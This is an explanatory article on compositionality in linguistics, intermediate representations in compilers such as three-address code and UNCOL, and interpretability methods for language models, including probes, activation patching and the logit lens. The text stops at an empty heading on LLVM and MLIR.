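# Compositionality and intermediate representations, from linguistics and compilers to language models

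## What are compositionality and intermediate representations?

Compositionality is the principle that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine its meaning. An intermediate representation is a structure that a system builds between its input and its output, such as the internal code of a compiler or a logical formula that a program derives from a sentence. Most linguists who study meaning assume compositionality, and nearly every modern compiler uses an intermediate representation. Engineers build neither into a large language model, which learns from text by predicting what comes next. Whether training produces something similar anyway is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what one is looking for.

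### The principle and its mathematical form

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004, last revised 2025) illustrates the principle with a small grammar. One rule joins the nouns "book" and "thieves" into the phrase "book thieves". Another joins that phrase to the verb "steal" to form "Book thieves steal". A rule's inputs are the immediate constituents of its output, and an expression's structure is the record of which rules were applied to which expressions to build it.

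Here, "determine" means that two expressions cannot differ in meaning unless they differ in structure or some pair of corresponding constituents differs in meaning. It does not imply that word meanings cause sentence meanings, or that people learn words before sentences.

The logician Richard Montague suggested a way to make this precise in 1970. Let $F$ be a syntactic rule that takes $k$ expressions and returns a larger one, and let $m$ be the function that assigns each expression its meaning. Then $m$ is compositional for $F$ if there is some operation $G$ on meanings such that, whenever $F$ applies,

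$$m(F(e_1,\ldots,e_k)) = G(m(e_1),\ldots,m(e_k)).$$

The left side of the equation is what we get by building the expression and then taking its meaning, and the right side is what we get by taking the meanings of the pieces and then combining them. Both must give the same meaning. Mathematicians call a map with this property a homomorphism, and a language is compositional when every syntactic rule has a matching $G$.

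"Caesar conquered Gaul" makes a good test case. Suppose, following the logician Gottlob Frege, that the meaning of a name is the thing it refers to and the meaning of a sentence is its truth value. The grammar needs two rules: $F_1$ joins a verb to a name and gives a verb phrase ("conquered Gaul"), and $F_2$ joins a name to a verb phrase and gives a sentence. The meaning of "Caesar" is the man and the meaning of "Gaul" is the region. The meaning of "conquered" can be the set of all pairs $(x, y)$ such that $x$ conquered $y$. Now the operations on meanings:

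- $G_1$ takes a set of pairs and a thing $y$, and returns everything that stands first in a pair with $y$. Applied to the meanings of "conquered" and "Gaul", it returns the set of those who conquered Gaul.
- $G_2$ takes a thing and a set, and returns "true" if the thing is in the set and "false" otherwise. Caesar is in the set of those who conquered Gaul, so the sentence comes out true.

"Cicero conquered Gaul" needs no new rule, only the meaning of "Cicero", and it comes out false.

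$G$ takes meanings as inputs, not words. "Tully" is another name for Cicero, so on this account "Tully conquered Gaul" must also be false. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates how strict this is. If "the kitten ate the treat" and "the treat was eaten by the kitten" mean the same, then no rule that later uses that meaning can depend on which noun was the subject, because the shared meaning no longer contains that information.

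The equation doesn't specify what meanings are. Under Frege's choice, every true sentence has the same meaning, which is far too coarse for most purposes. Many semanticists therefore use intensions, which are functions that map each possible situation to what the expression would refer to in it. The condition has the same form under either choice.

Discussions of the principle often mention two abilities of speakers, productivity and systematicity. Productivity is the ability to understand and produce an unbounded number of new expressions. A reader can understand a new sentence about book thieves who prefer short books because these fit better into a coat, whereas someone who has never seen the word "lugubrious" needs an explanation of it. Systematicity is the ability to understand expressions made by recombining the parts of others one already understands. Anyone who understands "the dog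 is asleep" and "the cat is awake" will generally understand "the dog is awake" too.

A speaker could be systematic without being productive in a language with two nouns, two predicates and no way to make longer sentences, because such a language has only four sentences. Compositionality concerns how a language pairs expressions with meanings, so it is distinct from both abilities. Linguists offer it as an explanation of both, but whether it is the best explanation is disputed.

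### Process, state and outcome

Montague's condition describes a language but leaves open how a person or machine that uses the language processes it. In *A Puzzle concerning Compositionality in Machines* (2020), the philosopher Ryan Nefdt separates three claims that people confuse when they call such a system compositional. A system has process compositionality if it arrives at the meaning of the whole by combining meaningful parts. A structure has state compositionality if it can be taken apart into meaningful units, however it came about. Outcome compositionality concerns only the output for a given input. For example, a program could turn "John kicked the bucket yesterday" into "John died yesterday" by swapping one string for another. Its output would be a compositional sentence, even though the program never handled any meanings.

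Nefdt regards process and state compositionality as theoretically independent, even if they usually coincide. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls state compositionality the weaker notion, which might suggest ranking the three notions with process at the top, but Nefdt has examples of both process without state and state without process. In his example of state without process, a child called Arthur has learned that "Rain is falling" fits exactly the occasions on which "It is raining" does. He also knows "This is an apple", yet "This apple is falling" baffles him. "Rain is falling" has meaningful parts, and Arthur may even recognise that it does, but he did not get its meaning from them. In the example of process without state, a learner of English describes solving an equation at a literal drawing board. She says that she solved for x and then "went back to the drawing board"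 to solve for y. She put the phrase together word by word, but her listeners hear the idiom and understand that she started over.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans, which Nefdt adapts, shows why the difference matters. It compares two systems that cover the same hundred sentences. The first stores each sentence as a separate primitive, while the second stores constituents and rules for combining them. One cannot tell the systems apart on those hundred sentences, but only the second gives any reason to expect that its user will understand a new sentence.

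The linguist Najoung Kim argues in *What does it take to convince ourselves that a system is exhibiting compositionality?* (2025) that process compositionality predicts particular generalisations to examples an AI system has not seen, while state compositionality does not. So correct behaviour on new combinations is necessary evidence for a compositional process, but not sufficient. A model that fails on an unseen example was not using the hypothesised procedure for that example. But many other procedures could produce the same finite set of right answers, so working out which one a successful model used usually takes evidence from inside the model.

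Kim also reasonably requires only that a compositional route be available to the system, not that the system use it every time. People store frequent phrases such as "I don't know" as ready-made chunks, but they can still put sentences together from their parts.

### A structure between input and output

In a compiler the corresponding machinery is out in the open. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can carry out. Take this line of source code:

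```
x = a + b * c
```

The compiler receives it as a string of characters and first builds a tree:

```
    =
   / \
  x   +
     / \
    a   *
       / \
      b   c
```

From the tree it then derives a list of simple instructions, using temporary names (here t1 and t2) that appear nowhere in the source:

```
t1 = b * c
t2 = a + t1
x  = t2
```

Compiler writers call this second form three-address code. Each instruction performs one basic operation, and the instructions are listed in an order a processor could execute. The tree and the list are both intermediate representations, which are forms of the program between the programmer's source code and machine code.

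If a is 2, b is 3 and c is 4, then t1 is 12 and t2 is 14, which is assigned to x. The 12 is an intermediate result, a value computed on the way to the answer. The intermediate representation is the structure that lays out the computation, and it stays the same whatever numbers go in. The two are easy to confuse when discussing neural networks, where one can look for either.

The tree shows that the multiplication comes first, which the string leaves implicit. Working from left to right, one would instead add 2 and 3 and then multiply by 4, which gives 20. The characters "a + b" are adjacent in the source, but they are not a constituent. Similarly, the English sentence "the boy who put the note in the book fell" contains the words "the book fell" in sequence, but it was the boy who fell.

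Montague's equation applies directly to the compiler's tree. The value of a "*" node is the product of the values of the two nodes below it, and the value of a "+" node is their sum. The three instructions list the steps of that calculation from the bottom of the tree up. A rule that builds a whole from its parts needs a structure such as this tree, because a string alone does not determine what the parts are.

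Rules of precedence determine how to group the parts of an expression in a programming language, but English often has no rule that settles the grouping. In "big dogs and cats", "big" can apply to the dogs alone or to the cats as well. "Somebody loves everybody" can mean that one person loves everyone, or that everyone is loved by someone, not necessarily the same person. Many linguists assign such a sentence two logical forms, which are unambiguous structures from which they compute the two meanings. A logical form serves much the same purpose for a sentence as the tree does for a line of code.

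However, the homomorphism condition does not require a separate level between the sentence and its meaning. Advocates of direct compositionality compute meanings from the surface expression, without hidden constituents, and accept more complicated grammatical categories and types of meaning as a result. They still need a derivation, which records which rules combined which expressions, but their rules don't need a second structure to work on.

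### Looking inside a language model

No engineer supplies a language model with a parser or with three-address code. Most current models are transformers, and their internals look quite different.

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, units of text that may be whole words or fragments. Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) say this list has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

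The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer takes the current vector at every position, computes something from it and adds the result to that vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, though many papers call it an activation.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a weighted sum

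$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is a vector derived from the hidden state at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. The other part of the layer, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately.

Attention moves information between positions, so the hidden state at one token can also hold information about other tokens. By the middle layers, the vector at "fell" may hold information about "boy" that an attention head copied there, and that information stays until a later layer removes it. A vector can also hold more properties than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The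 model turns these scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

One way to find out what a hidden state contains is to train a probe, a small model that reads some property from hidden states, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace how a series of studies made probes popular by testing whether syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length could be recovered from a layer. The weakness of probes is that the researcher picks the property and supplies the labels. The results may not reflect how the model works on the task it was trained for, according to a course chapter from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it.

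An intervention tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher edits the state and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Lincroft and colleagues describe a version called activation patching, which takes three runs. In the first, the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and in the second, "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". In the third, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer switches to "Paris", that state was enough to produce the Eiffel Tower answer in the new context. If the answer stays "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. One test provides little general evidence, so researchers repeat it across layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

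The logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger introduced in 2020, applies a model's unembedding to a hidden state from any layer, not just the last. This is possible because all of the model's hidden states have the same size, and it needs no extra training. The output is a ranking of tokens, roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the logit lens computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U h)$, where $h$ is the intermediate hidden state, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

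The logit lens takes little compute, and much of the later evidence about language models relies on it, but models are never trained to make their middle layers readable in this way. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT Neo, and proposed a variant with additional training. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), the logit lens's ranking of attention heads agreed less with that of trained lenses as models grew, though it still picked out the strongest heads. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, uses only the last ten layers in its analysis and treats the readout as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence.

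One of Lincroft and colleagues' examples shows how far a readout and a causal test can differ. At layer 20, the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the token "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower prompt. Yet moving that hidden state into the Colosseum prompt changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

Both main terms can be applied trivially to a transformer, as Kim shows for compositionality. If we call the tokens parts, their vectors meanings, and the pattern of which positions may draw on which others a syntax, then the output of any transformer is literally a function of the meanings of the parts and the way they combine. Calling a transformer compositional in this sense is uninformative. The claim becomes informative only when someone specifies particular parts, meanings and a way of combining them, so that it could turn out false.

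"Intermediate representation" has a similar problem, made worse because different fields use the term differently. In computer science it means a designed structure with a documented format that the next stage of the program reads. In machine learning it often just means a hidden layer. Barez and colleagues, for example, give the title "Understanding Intermediate Representations" to a chapter on probes, the logit lens and similar tools. Every transformer has intermediate representations in this second sense, because it has layers between its input and its output. To show that a hidden state works like the compiler's tree, one would have to find a definite structure in it and show that editing that structure changes the model's behaviour in the predicted way.

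## Why did linguists adopt compositionality, and what counts against it?

Linguists took the principle of compositionality from logic. The designer of a logical language can choose its grammar and its meanings together, so that each rule of grammar has a matching rule of meaning. Nobody designed English, so linguists have to argue about whether it is compositional. Many of them adopted the principle because it seemed to explain how people understand new sentences. That explanation has turned out weaker than it looked, but the theories that linguists built on the principle have been successful.

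### From Frege to Montague

Philosophers analysed particular sentences compositionally long before anyone stated a general principle. Peter Pagin and Dag Westerståhl, in their survey *Compositionality*, trace early statements of the idea to an Indian commentary of the 4th or 5th century and to Peter Abelard in the 12th. In the 14th century John Buridan held that a complex expression signifies the sum of what its non-logical terms signify. But a sum ignores order, so on his account "All cats are pets" and "All pets are cats" would mean the same. The medieval logicians apparently lacked the general concept of a function, whose output can depend on the order of its inputs.

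Gottlob Frege usually gets the credit for the modern principle of compositionality. In 1892 he argued that replacing a word in a sentence with another that has the same reference leaves the sentence's reference unchanged. In a letter of about 1914 he wrote that we can understand sentences we have never heard because we construct their sense out of parts that correspond to words. For Frege, the sense of a sentence is the thought it expresses. "Cicero is identical to Cicero" and "Cicero is identical to Tully" are both true, but only the second is informative, so Frege gave them different senses.

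Whether he held the principle in general is less certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he clearly accepted substitution for reference, but scholars disagree about sense. His context principle, from *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), was that philosophers should look for what a word means only within whole sentences. If words get their meaning from sentences, then sentences can't also get theirs from words. But compositionality requires only that word meanings determine sentence meanings, not that they explain them, and Szabó (2008) points out in *The Case for Compositionality* that determination can run both ways. In Newton's second law, for example, force and acceleration determine each other once the mass is given, and word and sentence meanings could determine each other in the same way.

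Rudolf Carnap showed in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947) why a compositional account of meaning needs more than reference. "Caesar conquered Gaul" and "Cicero is identical to Cicero" are both true. If "necessarily" is added to the front of each, the sentence about Caesar becomes false while the one about Cicero stays true. So the truth value of the longer sentence is not determined by the truth value of the shorter one. Carnap therefore used intensions, which specify a sentence's truth value in every possible situation. A sentence with "necessarily" in front is then true if the original sentence is true in all of those situations. Semanticists have often handled apparent violations of compositionality in the same way, by giving the parts of a sentence richer meanings.

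Linguists adopted compositionality to explain how speakers with a limited vocabulary and limited memory can produce countless sentences. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor argued in 1963 that a theory of meaning has to explain this ability in finite terms. A list of words and a list of rules would be enough if the rules gave the meanings of sentences nobody had yet heard. Hilary Putnam used the term "compositional" in a 1960 lecture, and Fodor and Katz seem to have been the first to print it, in 1964.

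Richard Montague gave compositionality a mathematical form. In "Universal Grammar" (1970) he claimed that there was "no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians". He then wrote grammars for parts of English that paired every syntactic rule with a semantic rule.

### A derivation in Montague's style

A name such as "Mia" refers to a thing, but "every kitten" doesn't refer to any one thing, so it isn't obvious what it could contribute to the sentence "every kitten sleeps". Montague treated the meaning of "every kitten" as a function that takes the meaning of a verb phrase, such as "sleeps", as its input.

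Lambda notation is a way to write functions without naming them. For example, $\lambda x.\,x+1$ is the function that takes a number and returns the next one. Leaving out intensions, which Montague's own system included, the three words get these meanings:

- "kitten": $\lambda x.\,\text{kitten}(x)$, which returns "true" for kittens and "false" for everything else
- "sleeps": $\lambda x.\,\text{sleeps}(x)$, which does the same for things that sleep
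- "every": $\lambda P.\lambda Q.\,\forall x\,(P(x)\rightarrow Q(x))$, which takes two such functions and returns "true" if everything that satisfies $P$ also satisfies $Q$

The grammar joins "every" to "kitten", and the matching semantic rule applies the meaning of "every" to the meaning of "kitten". This puts "kitten" in the place of $P$:

$$\lambda Q.\,\forall x\,(\text{kitten}(x)\rightarrow Q(x))$$

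The grammar then joins "every kitten" to "sleeps", and the semantic rule again applies one meaning to the other:

$$\forall x\,(\text{kitten}(x)\rightarrow \text{sleeps}(x))$$

Suppose a small world has two kittens, Mia and Tom, and a dog, Rex, and only Mia and Rex are asleep. The formula is false, because Tom is a kitten and does not sleep. To get "some kitten sleeps", we change only one word. "Some" means $\lambda P.\lambda Q.\,\exists x\,(P(x)\wedge Q(x))$, and the same two steps give a formula that is true in this world, because Mia is a kitten and sleeps. "Mia sleeps" can also use the same rule if the name means $\lambda P.\,P(\text{mia})$, the function that checks whether a property holds of Mia.

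### Does a sentence need a logical form?

The formula in the last step is an intermediate representation because it comes between the English sentence and the state of affairs that makes the sentence true. In "The Proper Treatment of Quantification in Ordinary English" (1973), Montague likewise translated English into formulas of an intensional logic and then interpreted the formulas.

This step is a convenience. Let $t$ be the translation from English into logic and $i$ the interpretation of the logic. If both are compositional, then for any rule $F$ of English there is an operation $H$ on formulas and an operation $G$ on meanings such that

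$$i(t(F(a,b))) = i(H(t(a),t(b))) = G(i(t(a)),\,i(t(b))).$$

$H$ doesn't appear at either end of this line, so we can go straight from the meanings of $a$ and $b$ to the meaning of the whole. In the kitten example, "every" can be the operation that takes two sets and returns "true" if the first lies inside the second. The set of kittens is {Mia, Tom} and the set of sleepers is {Mia, Rex}, so the operation returns "false", and we never needed a formula. In another 1970 paper, "English as a Formal Language", Montague interpreted English directly. We would need the formulas only if some rule depended on how a formula is written, for instance by treating two equivalent formulas differently.

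Many linguists want a logical form for another reason, which is that the words of a sentence may not fix its structure. "Somebody loves everybody" has two readings:

- $\exists x\,\forall y\,\text{loves}(x,y)$: some one person loves everyone.
- $\forall y\,\exists x\,\text{loves}(x,y)$: everyone has somebody who loves them.

One reading is true and the other false in a world of two people who each love only themselves, because everyone there is loved but nobody loves everybody. Yet the sentence seems to have one subject, one verb and one object, and no word in it looks ambiguous. Either the words or the structure must be ambiguous after all, or meaning depends on something else as well.

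The linguist Robert May argued in 1977 that the sentence has more structure than is pronounced. On this approach it has two underlying forms, roughly "[somebody 1] [[everybody 2] [1 loves 2]]" and "[everybody 2] [[somebody 1] [1 loves 2]]". The numbers beside "loves" mark silent elements, called traces, which serve as its subject and object. The outer quantifier takes wider scope. This logical form is part of the grammar, and the rules of meaning apply to it instead of to the words as pronounced. It is an intermediate representation, and unlike Montague's formulas it contains a distinction that the surface sentence lacks.

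Advocates of direct compositionality, such as Pauline Jacobson, do without the silent elements. They can, for example, give the verb two related meanings. Let $O$ be the meaning of the object and $S$ the meaning of the subject, and let "loves" mean either of these:

$$\lambda O.\lambda S.\,S(\lambda x.\,O(\lambda y.\,\text{loves}(x,y)))$$

$$\lambda O.\lambda S.\,O(\lambda y.\,S(\lambda x.\,\text{loves}(x,y)))$$

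With $S$ as "somebody" and $O$ as "everybody", the upper line gives the reading on which one person loves everybody, and the lower line gives, for the same word order, the reading on which each person is loved by somebody.

Other semanticists deny that the sentence is ambiguous and give it one meaning that leaves the scope open. Szabó is right that each of these proposals goes against appearances, so its defenders need independent reasons for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no single piece of data is likely to decide between logical form and direct compositionality. This matters when looking for compositionality inside a machine, because a system could combine meanings correctly without building a separate logical form.

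### What productivity and systematicity show

The argument from productivity starts from the fact that people understand sentences they have never met. The proposed explanation has three steps:

1. A new sentence has familiar parts, which familiar rules put together.
2. The speaker knows what the parts mean and knows the rules.
3. Anyone who knows these things can work out what the sentence means.

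Compositionality is supposed to explain step 3. If the meanings of the parts and the structure of the whole determine what the whole means, then a speaker who knows both has everything needed to work out that meaning.

However, step 3 can hold in a language that isn't compositional. A language could be just like English, except that a sentence whose subject begins with a vowel means the opposite of what it would mean in English. "Constantinople is large" would mean that the city is large, and "Istanbul is large" would mean that it is not. If the two names have the same meaning, compositionality fails. Yet anybody could learn the rule and apply it to new sentences. The argument supports the claim that speakers can compute the meanings of new sentences from something they know. As Pagin and Westerståhl stress, computability does not entail compositionality, because the computation may use the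 words themselves as well as their meanings.

Chess notation has a similar gap. The entry "Nb5" records that a knight moved to the square b5, but not which knight or from where, so a reader has to work this out from the earlier moves. Players can still easily follow records of games they have never seen. One can save compositionality by holding that "Nb5" only means "some knight moves to b5", but then the meaning of the entry no longer identifies the move.

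Szabó also doubts that the sentences we hear are a fair sample of the language, because speakers would presumably avoid any that defeated the usual method of interpretation. And since people can memorise exceptions, the fact that they generally understand new sentences cannot rule out isolated exceptions to compositionality.

The argument from systematicity is similar but concerns how people recombine familiar phrases. Someone who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" knows four phrases and a rule for joining a noun phrase to a verb phrase, so they can also understand "the dog is awake" and "the cat is asleep". Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn later used the same observation in an argument about the architecture of the mind.

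This argument supports a slightly weaker conclusion than the argument from productivity does, because a speaker who understands the new sentence already understood two whole sentences and may have drawn on them. It is also unclear whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" understands "within a watch". Szabó's example is "tall car". Understanding it arguably requires knowing how to compare cars by height, and someone could understand "red car" and "tall building" without knowing this. Fodor answered such cases by saying that if a recombination makes no sense to us, there was nothing to understand, but then no example could count against systematicity.

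Language models have made both arguments harder to assess. They produce and process new sentences, and if they do so without compositional processing, then the abilities that compositionality was meant to explain can exist without it. In favor of compositionality, Pagin and Westerståhl suggest that compositional rules may need fewer processing steps than the alternatives. That would be a reason to expect listeners to use them, since listeners have to understand quickly, but the idea needs more work.

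The better reason for the principle's success in linguistics is that semanticists who assume it have repeatedly found reasonable theories for constructions that looked like exceptions. For example, "A man is walking in the park" and "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park" are true in exactly the same circumstances, but if the next sentence is "He whistles", "he" has a natural antecedent only after the first. Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof responded with a dynamic theory, in which the meaning of a sentence includes what it makes available to the sentences after it. Linguists who accepted an exception would have had less reason to look for such a theory. Still, this support is fairly modest. Szabó notes that satisfactory theories cover only small fragments of any language, and that the repairs are often complicated and lack independent motivation.

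### Idioms, context and constructions

Pelletier remarks in *Semantic Compositionality* that some linguists have heard that compositionality is the fundamental truth of semantics, and others that it is thoroughly wrong. Idioms are the most familiar objection. "Mary kicked the bucket" can mean that Mary died, which no one could work out from the meanings of "kick" and "bucket". Ray Jackendoff estimated that English has about 25,000 idioms.

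One reply is to treat "kick the bucket" as a single vocabulary item that speakers learn as they learn a word. This fits the phrase's behaviour quite well, because "The bucket was kicked by John" loses the idiomatic meaning. But defenders of compositionality need some test for idioms other than their failure to be compositional, or the reply is circular.

"Pull strings" needs a different treatment because it keeps its idiomatic meaning in the passive, as in "Strings were pulled to secure Henry his position", and because the adjective in "pull legal strings" modifies one part of the idiom. The linguists Nunberg, Sag and Wasow proposed in 1994 that "pull" and "strings" each have an idiomatic meaning, which the ordinary rules combine. Their proposal requires an explanation of why the idiomatic "pull" does not go with other nouns. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science questions whether a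 fully compositional account of such idioms would be feasible or accurate. Idioms show that the literal meanings of words are not always enough, but they are compatible with a compositional grammar that has extra entries.

Ambiguous words are an easier problem for compositionality. In "I saw a crane pick up a steel beam", most people use the rest of the sentence to work out that "crane" means a machine and not a bird. Semanticists reply that there are two words spelled "crane", that each gives the sentence a well-formed meaning, and that people choose between those meanings in a separate process, using their knowledge of the world.

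Other expressions depend on the situation in which someone uses them. Charles Travis gives the example of a brown maple leaf painted green. "This leaf is green" seems true if we are sorting leaves for decoration and false if we are identifying the species, although the words and structure are the same. One reply is that the difference comes from "green", whose contribution to the sentence's meaning may vary with the occasion. This preserves compositionality, but it moves much of the explanation into the meanings of single words.

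Philippe Schlenker's example is harder, because the shift happens inside a sentence. On 4 January 2000, "He left two days ago" and "He left on 2 January 2000" convey the same information about the same man. Now put each into a longer sentence:

- "Over the years, John told me that he left two days ago."
- "Over the years, John told me that he left on 2 January 2000."

The sentence with "two days ago" means that John has said many times that he left two days before he was speaking, while the other means that he has kept naming the same date. So "two days ago" must contribute more to the sentence than the day it picks out on the occasion. The usual reply is that it contributes its standing meaning, a rule that takes any day and returns the day two days earlier. "Over the years, John told me" can then supply many days to apply the rule to. A rival reply lets the relevant context change from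 one part of the sentence to another. Either way, semanticists keep compositionality by giving up a simpler view of what the parts mean.

Construction grammarians such as William Croft and Adele Goldberg reject the idea that meanings are building blocks. They describe language as a stock of constructions, which pair a form with a meaning and often have open slots, as in "X takes Y for granted". Some constructions are frozen phrases, and others are almost as general as rules. If partly flexible patterns are as common as these linguists claim, they are central to language and fully regular combination is marginal.

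Montague's equation can accommodate much of this. It lets every syntactic rule have its own operation on meanings, so "X takes Y for granted" can be a rule with two inputs and a special operation. Pagin and Westerståhl make a similar suggestion about idioms. But these special operations make the theory more complicated. Many semanticists want a handful of general operations, whereas a speaker with thousands of constructions would have thousands of special rules to learn. The disagreement is therefore more about how general the rules are than about whether meaning is compositional in Montague's sense.

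### Is the principle trivial?

These replies may make compositionality seem impossible to refute. Szabó imagines that "Grass is green" means that grass is green during the week and not at weekends. Even this would be compatible with compositionality if the word "green" changed its meaning every Saturday. Wlodek Zadrozny proved a theorem to this effect in *From compositional to systematic semantics* (1994).

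Let $m$ assign meanings to expressions in any way at all, and write $s.t$ for the expression that joins $s$ to $t$. Zadrozny proved that there is always a new assignment $\mu$ such that

$$\mu(s.t)=\mu(s)(\mu(t)) \quad\text{and}\quad \mu(s)(s)=m(s).$$

The left equation makes $\mu$ compositional, because the meaning of the whole comes from applying one part's meaning to the other's. The right equation lets us recover any expression's old meaning from its new one.

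His example is "high seas", which means the open sea and has nothing to do with height. The new meaning of "high" is a table of inputs and outputs:

$$\mu(\text{high}) = \{\langle \text{high}, m(\text{high})\rangle,\ \langle \mu(\text{wall}), \mu(\text{high.wall})\rangle,\ \langle \mu(\text{seas}), \mu(\text{high.seas})\rangle\}$$

The table returns the meaning of "high wall" for "wall" and the meaning of "high seas" for "seas". We add a row to cover "high building". "High seas" no longer counts as an exception, because the table treats every phrase as a special case. Zadrozny observes in *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* that one could even use the same method to assign meanings to the letters of the alphabet and have sentence meanings depend on them. Theo Janssen had reached a similar result in 1983 by changing the syntax instead of the meanings.

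Kazmi and Pelletier replied in 1998 that a semanticist who can give a compositional analysis need not accept it. Someone who analyses "pull strings" as non-compositional may be making a claim about how idioms work, and showing that another encoding exists does not refute that claim.

Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, argues that the problem lies in how the encoding treats synonyms. A real counterexample to compositionality needs two expressions that have the same meaning, but where swapping one for the other changes the meaning of a larger expression. Suppose that "child doctor" and "paediatrician" are synonyms, and that John wrongly thinks paediatricians are a special kind of child doctor. Then "John believes that Fred is a child doctor" may be true while "John believes that Fred is a paediatrician" is false. Zadrozny's construction removes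 this counterexample by giving the two terms different tables, so that they are no longer synonyms, but this teaches us nothing about belief or doctors. Westerståhl adds that a much simpler method does the same thing. It makes the new meaning of each expression the pair of the expression and its old meaning. No two expressions then have the same meaning, so no counterexample can arise.

Lappin and Zadrozny answered in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning* that synonyms can keep identical meanings under a compositional encoding. But if "child doctor" and "paediatrician" have the same new meaning, a compositional encoding must give the two sentences about John the same new meaning, although their old meanings differed. So a re-encoding has to give up one of the two judgements that made the example a problem, either that the terms have the same meaning or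 that the sentences have different ones.

The principle therefore has content once linguists have fixed the grammar and decided which expressions mean the same. Zadrozny's own examples include two grammars for numerals. One builds 582 by putting 2 to the right of 58, and the value of the whole is ten times 58 plus 2. The same formula works for every numeral. The other grammar puts 5 to the left of 82. Zadrozny proved that no polynomial in the values of the two parts gives the right answer for this grammar. If numerals may begin with a zero, no function does, because "7" and "07" have the same value but putting a 5 in front gives 57 and 507. Only a change to the grammar, or to what numerals mean, would make this language compositional. Designers of notations are free to make such changes, which is why, as Westerståhl observes in *Questions about Compositionality*, computer scientists treat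 compositionality as a desirable design principle while linguists and philosophers still argue about whether it is true.

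## Why did compilers and early language software use intermediate representations?

Compiler writers used intermediate representations mainly to save work. Running five programming languages on four kinds of machine takes 5 × 4 = 20 compilers if every combination has its own. With a shared intermediate language, it takes five front ends, which translate the programming languages into the intermediate language, and four back ends, which translate the intermediate language into each machine's own code. That makes nine programs, each only part of a compiler. Adding a sixth language then requires one more front end instead of four more compilers. Designers of software for translating human languages found the same argument attractive, but the approach worked less well for them.

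### UNCOL

In 1958 a committee of SHARE, an association of IBM computer users, proposed an intermediate language called UNCOL (Universal Computer Oriented Language). The committee wrote that the idea had been discussed since at least 1954, in a passage reproduced by HOPL, an online encyclopedia of programming languages.

Melvin Conway, in *Proposal for an UNCOL*, published a concrete design that October. He had an extra reason for wanting an intermediate language. His compiler had to run on a Univac 1, whose memory was so small that the compiler had to store the half-translated program on tape. Conway's language has only two kinds of instruction, one that copies a value from one place to another and one that executes an operation. An operation finds its inputs in the places A0 and A1 and leaves its result in R0. T0 is temporary storage. The formula Y = (B*C) + D, read from the right, becomes:

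```
(D, T0)     copy D to T0
(C, A1)     copy C to A1
(B, A0)     copy B to A0
X(*)        multiply
(R0, A0)    copy the product to A0
(T0, A1)    copy D from T0 to A1
X(+)        add
(R0, Y)     copy the sum to Y
```

Moving the value through T0 is wasteful, so Conway allows a simplification that deletes the first line and replaces (T0, A1) with (D, A1). He forbids a similar shortcut that would leave a value in A1 while another operation runs, because on a real machine A1 might be a register that the operation overwrites. He also found that the simpler he made this imaginary computer, the easier it was to produce efficient code for a real one, and concluded that universality and efficiency go together.

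Nobody completed UNCOL. Stavros Macrakis blamed the state of the field in his 1993 paper "UNCOL to ANDF", which OSdata.com's history *UNCOL* quotes. There was no standard character code, so UNCOL's designers would have had to invent one, and one proposed code had over 500 characters. Record and pointer types were new or did not yet exist. Many critics could not see how to get an UNCOL compiler running on a new machine.

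However, Macrakis was promoting ANDF, a newer format meant to succeed where UNCOL had failed. The ANDF project broke up shortly after he wrote the paper, and according to OSdata.com, ANDF had trouble expressing a wider range of language features. Compiler technology was far more mature by then, so immature technology can't be the whole explanation.

Macrakis's remarks about using C as an intermediate language suggest another one. C leaves some things too vague, such as the precision of integers, which a back end needs. It also settles some things too early. C always passes parameters by value, so a back end can't choose another method that suits its machine better. And C has no exceptions, so the front end for a language that has them must imitate them in ordinary C, and the C compiler cannot recognize that code as exception handling. A good intermediate language has to specify what the program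 does and leave open how each machine should do it. How much to specify depends on the languages and machines involved, which is a problem for a universal language.

Less ambitious intermediate languages did well. A University of Virginia report, *ANDF: Finally an UNCOL After 30 Years*, lists P-code, which supported Pascal; U-code, a descendant of P-code that supported several languages; and OCODE, which supported BCPL.

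### LLVM and MLIR

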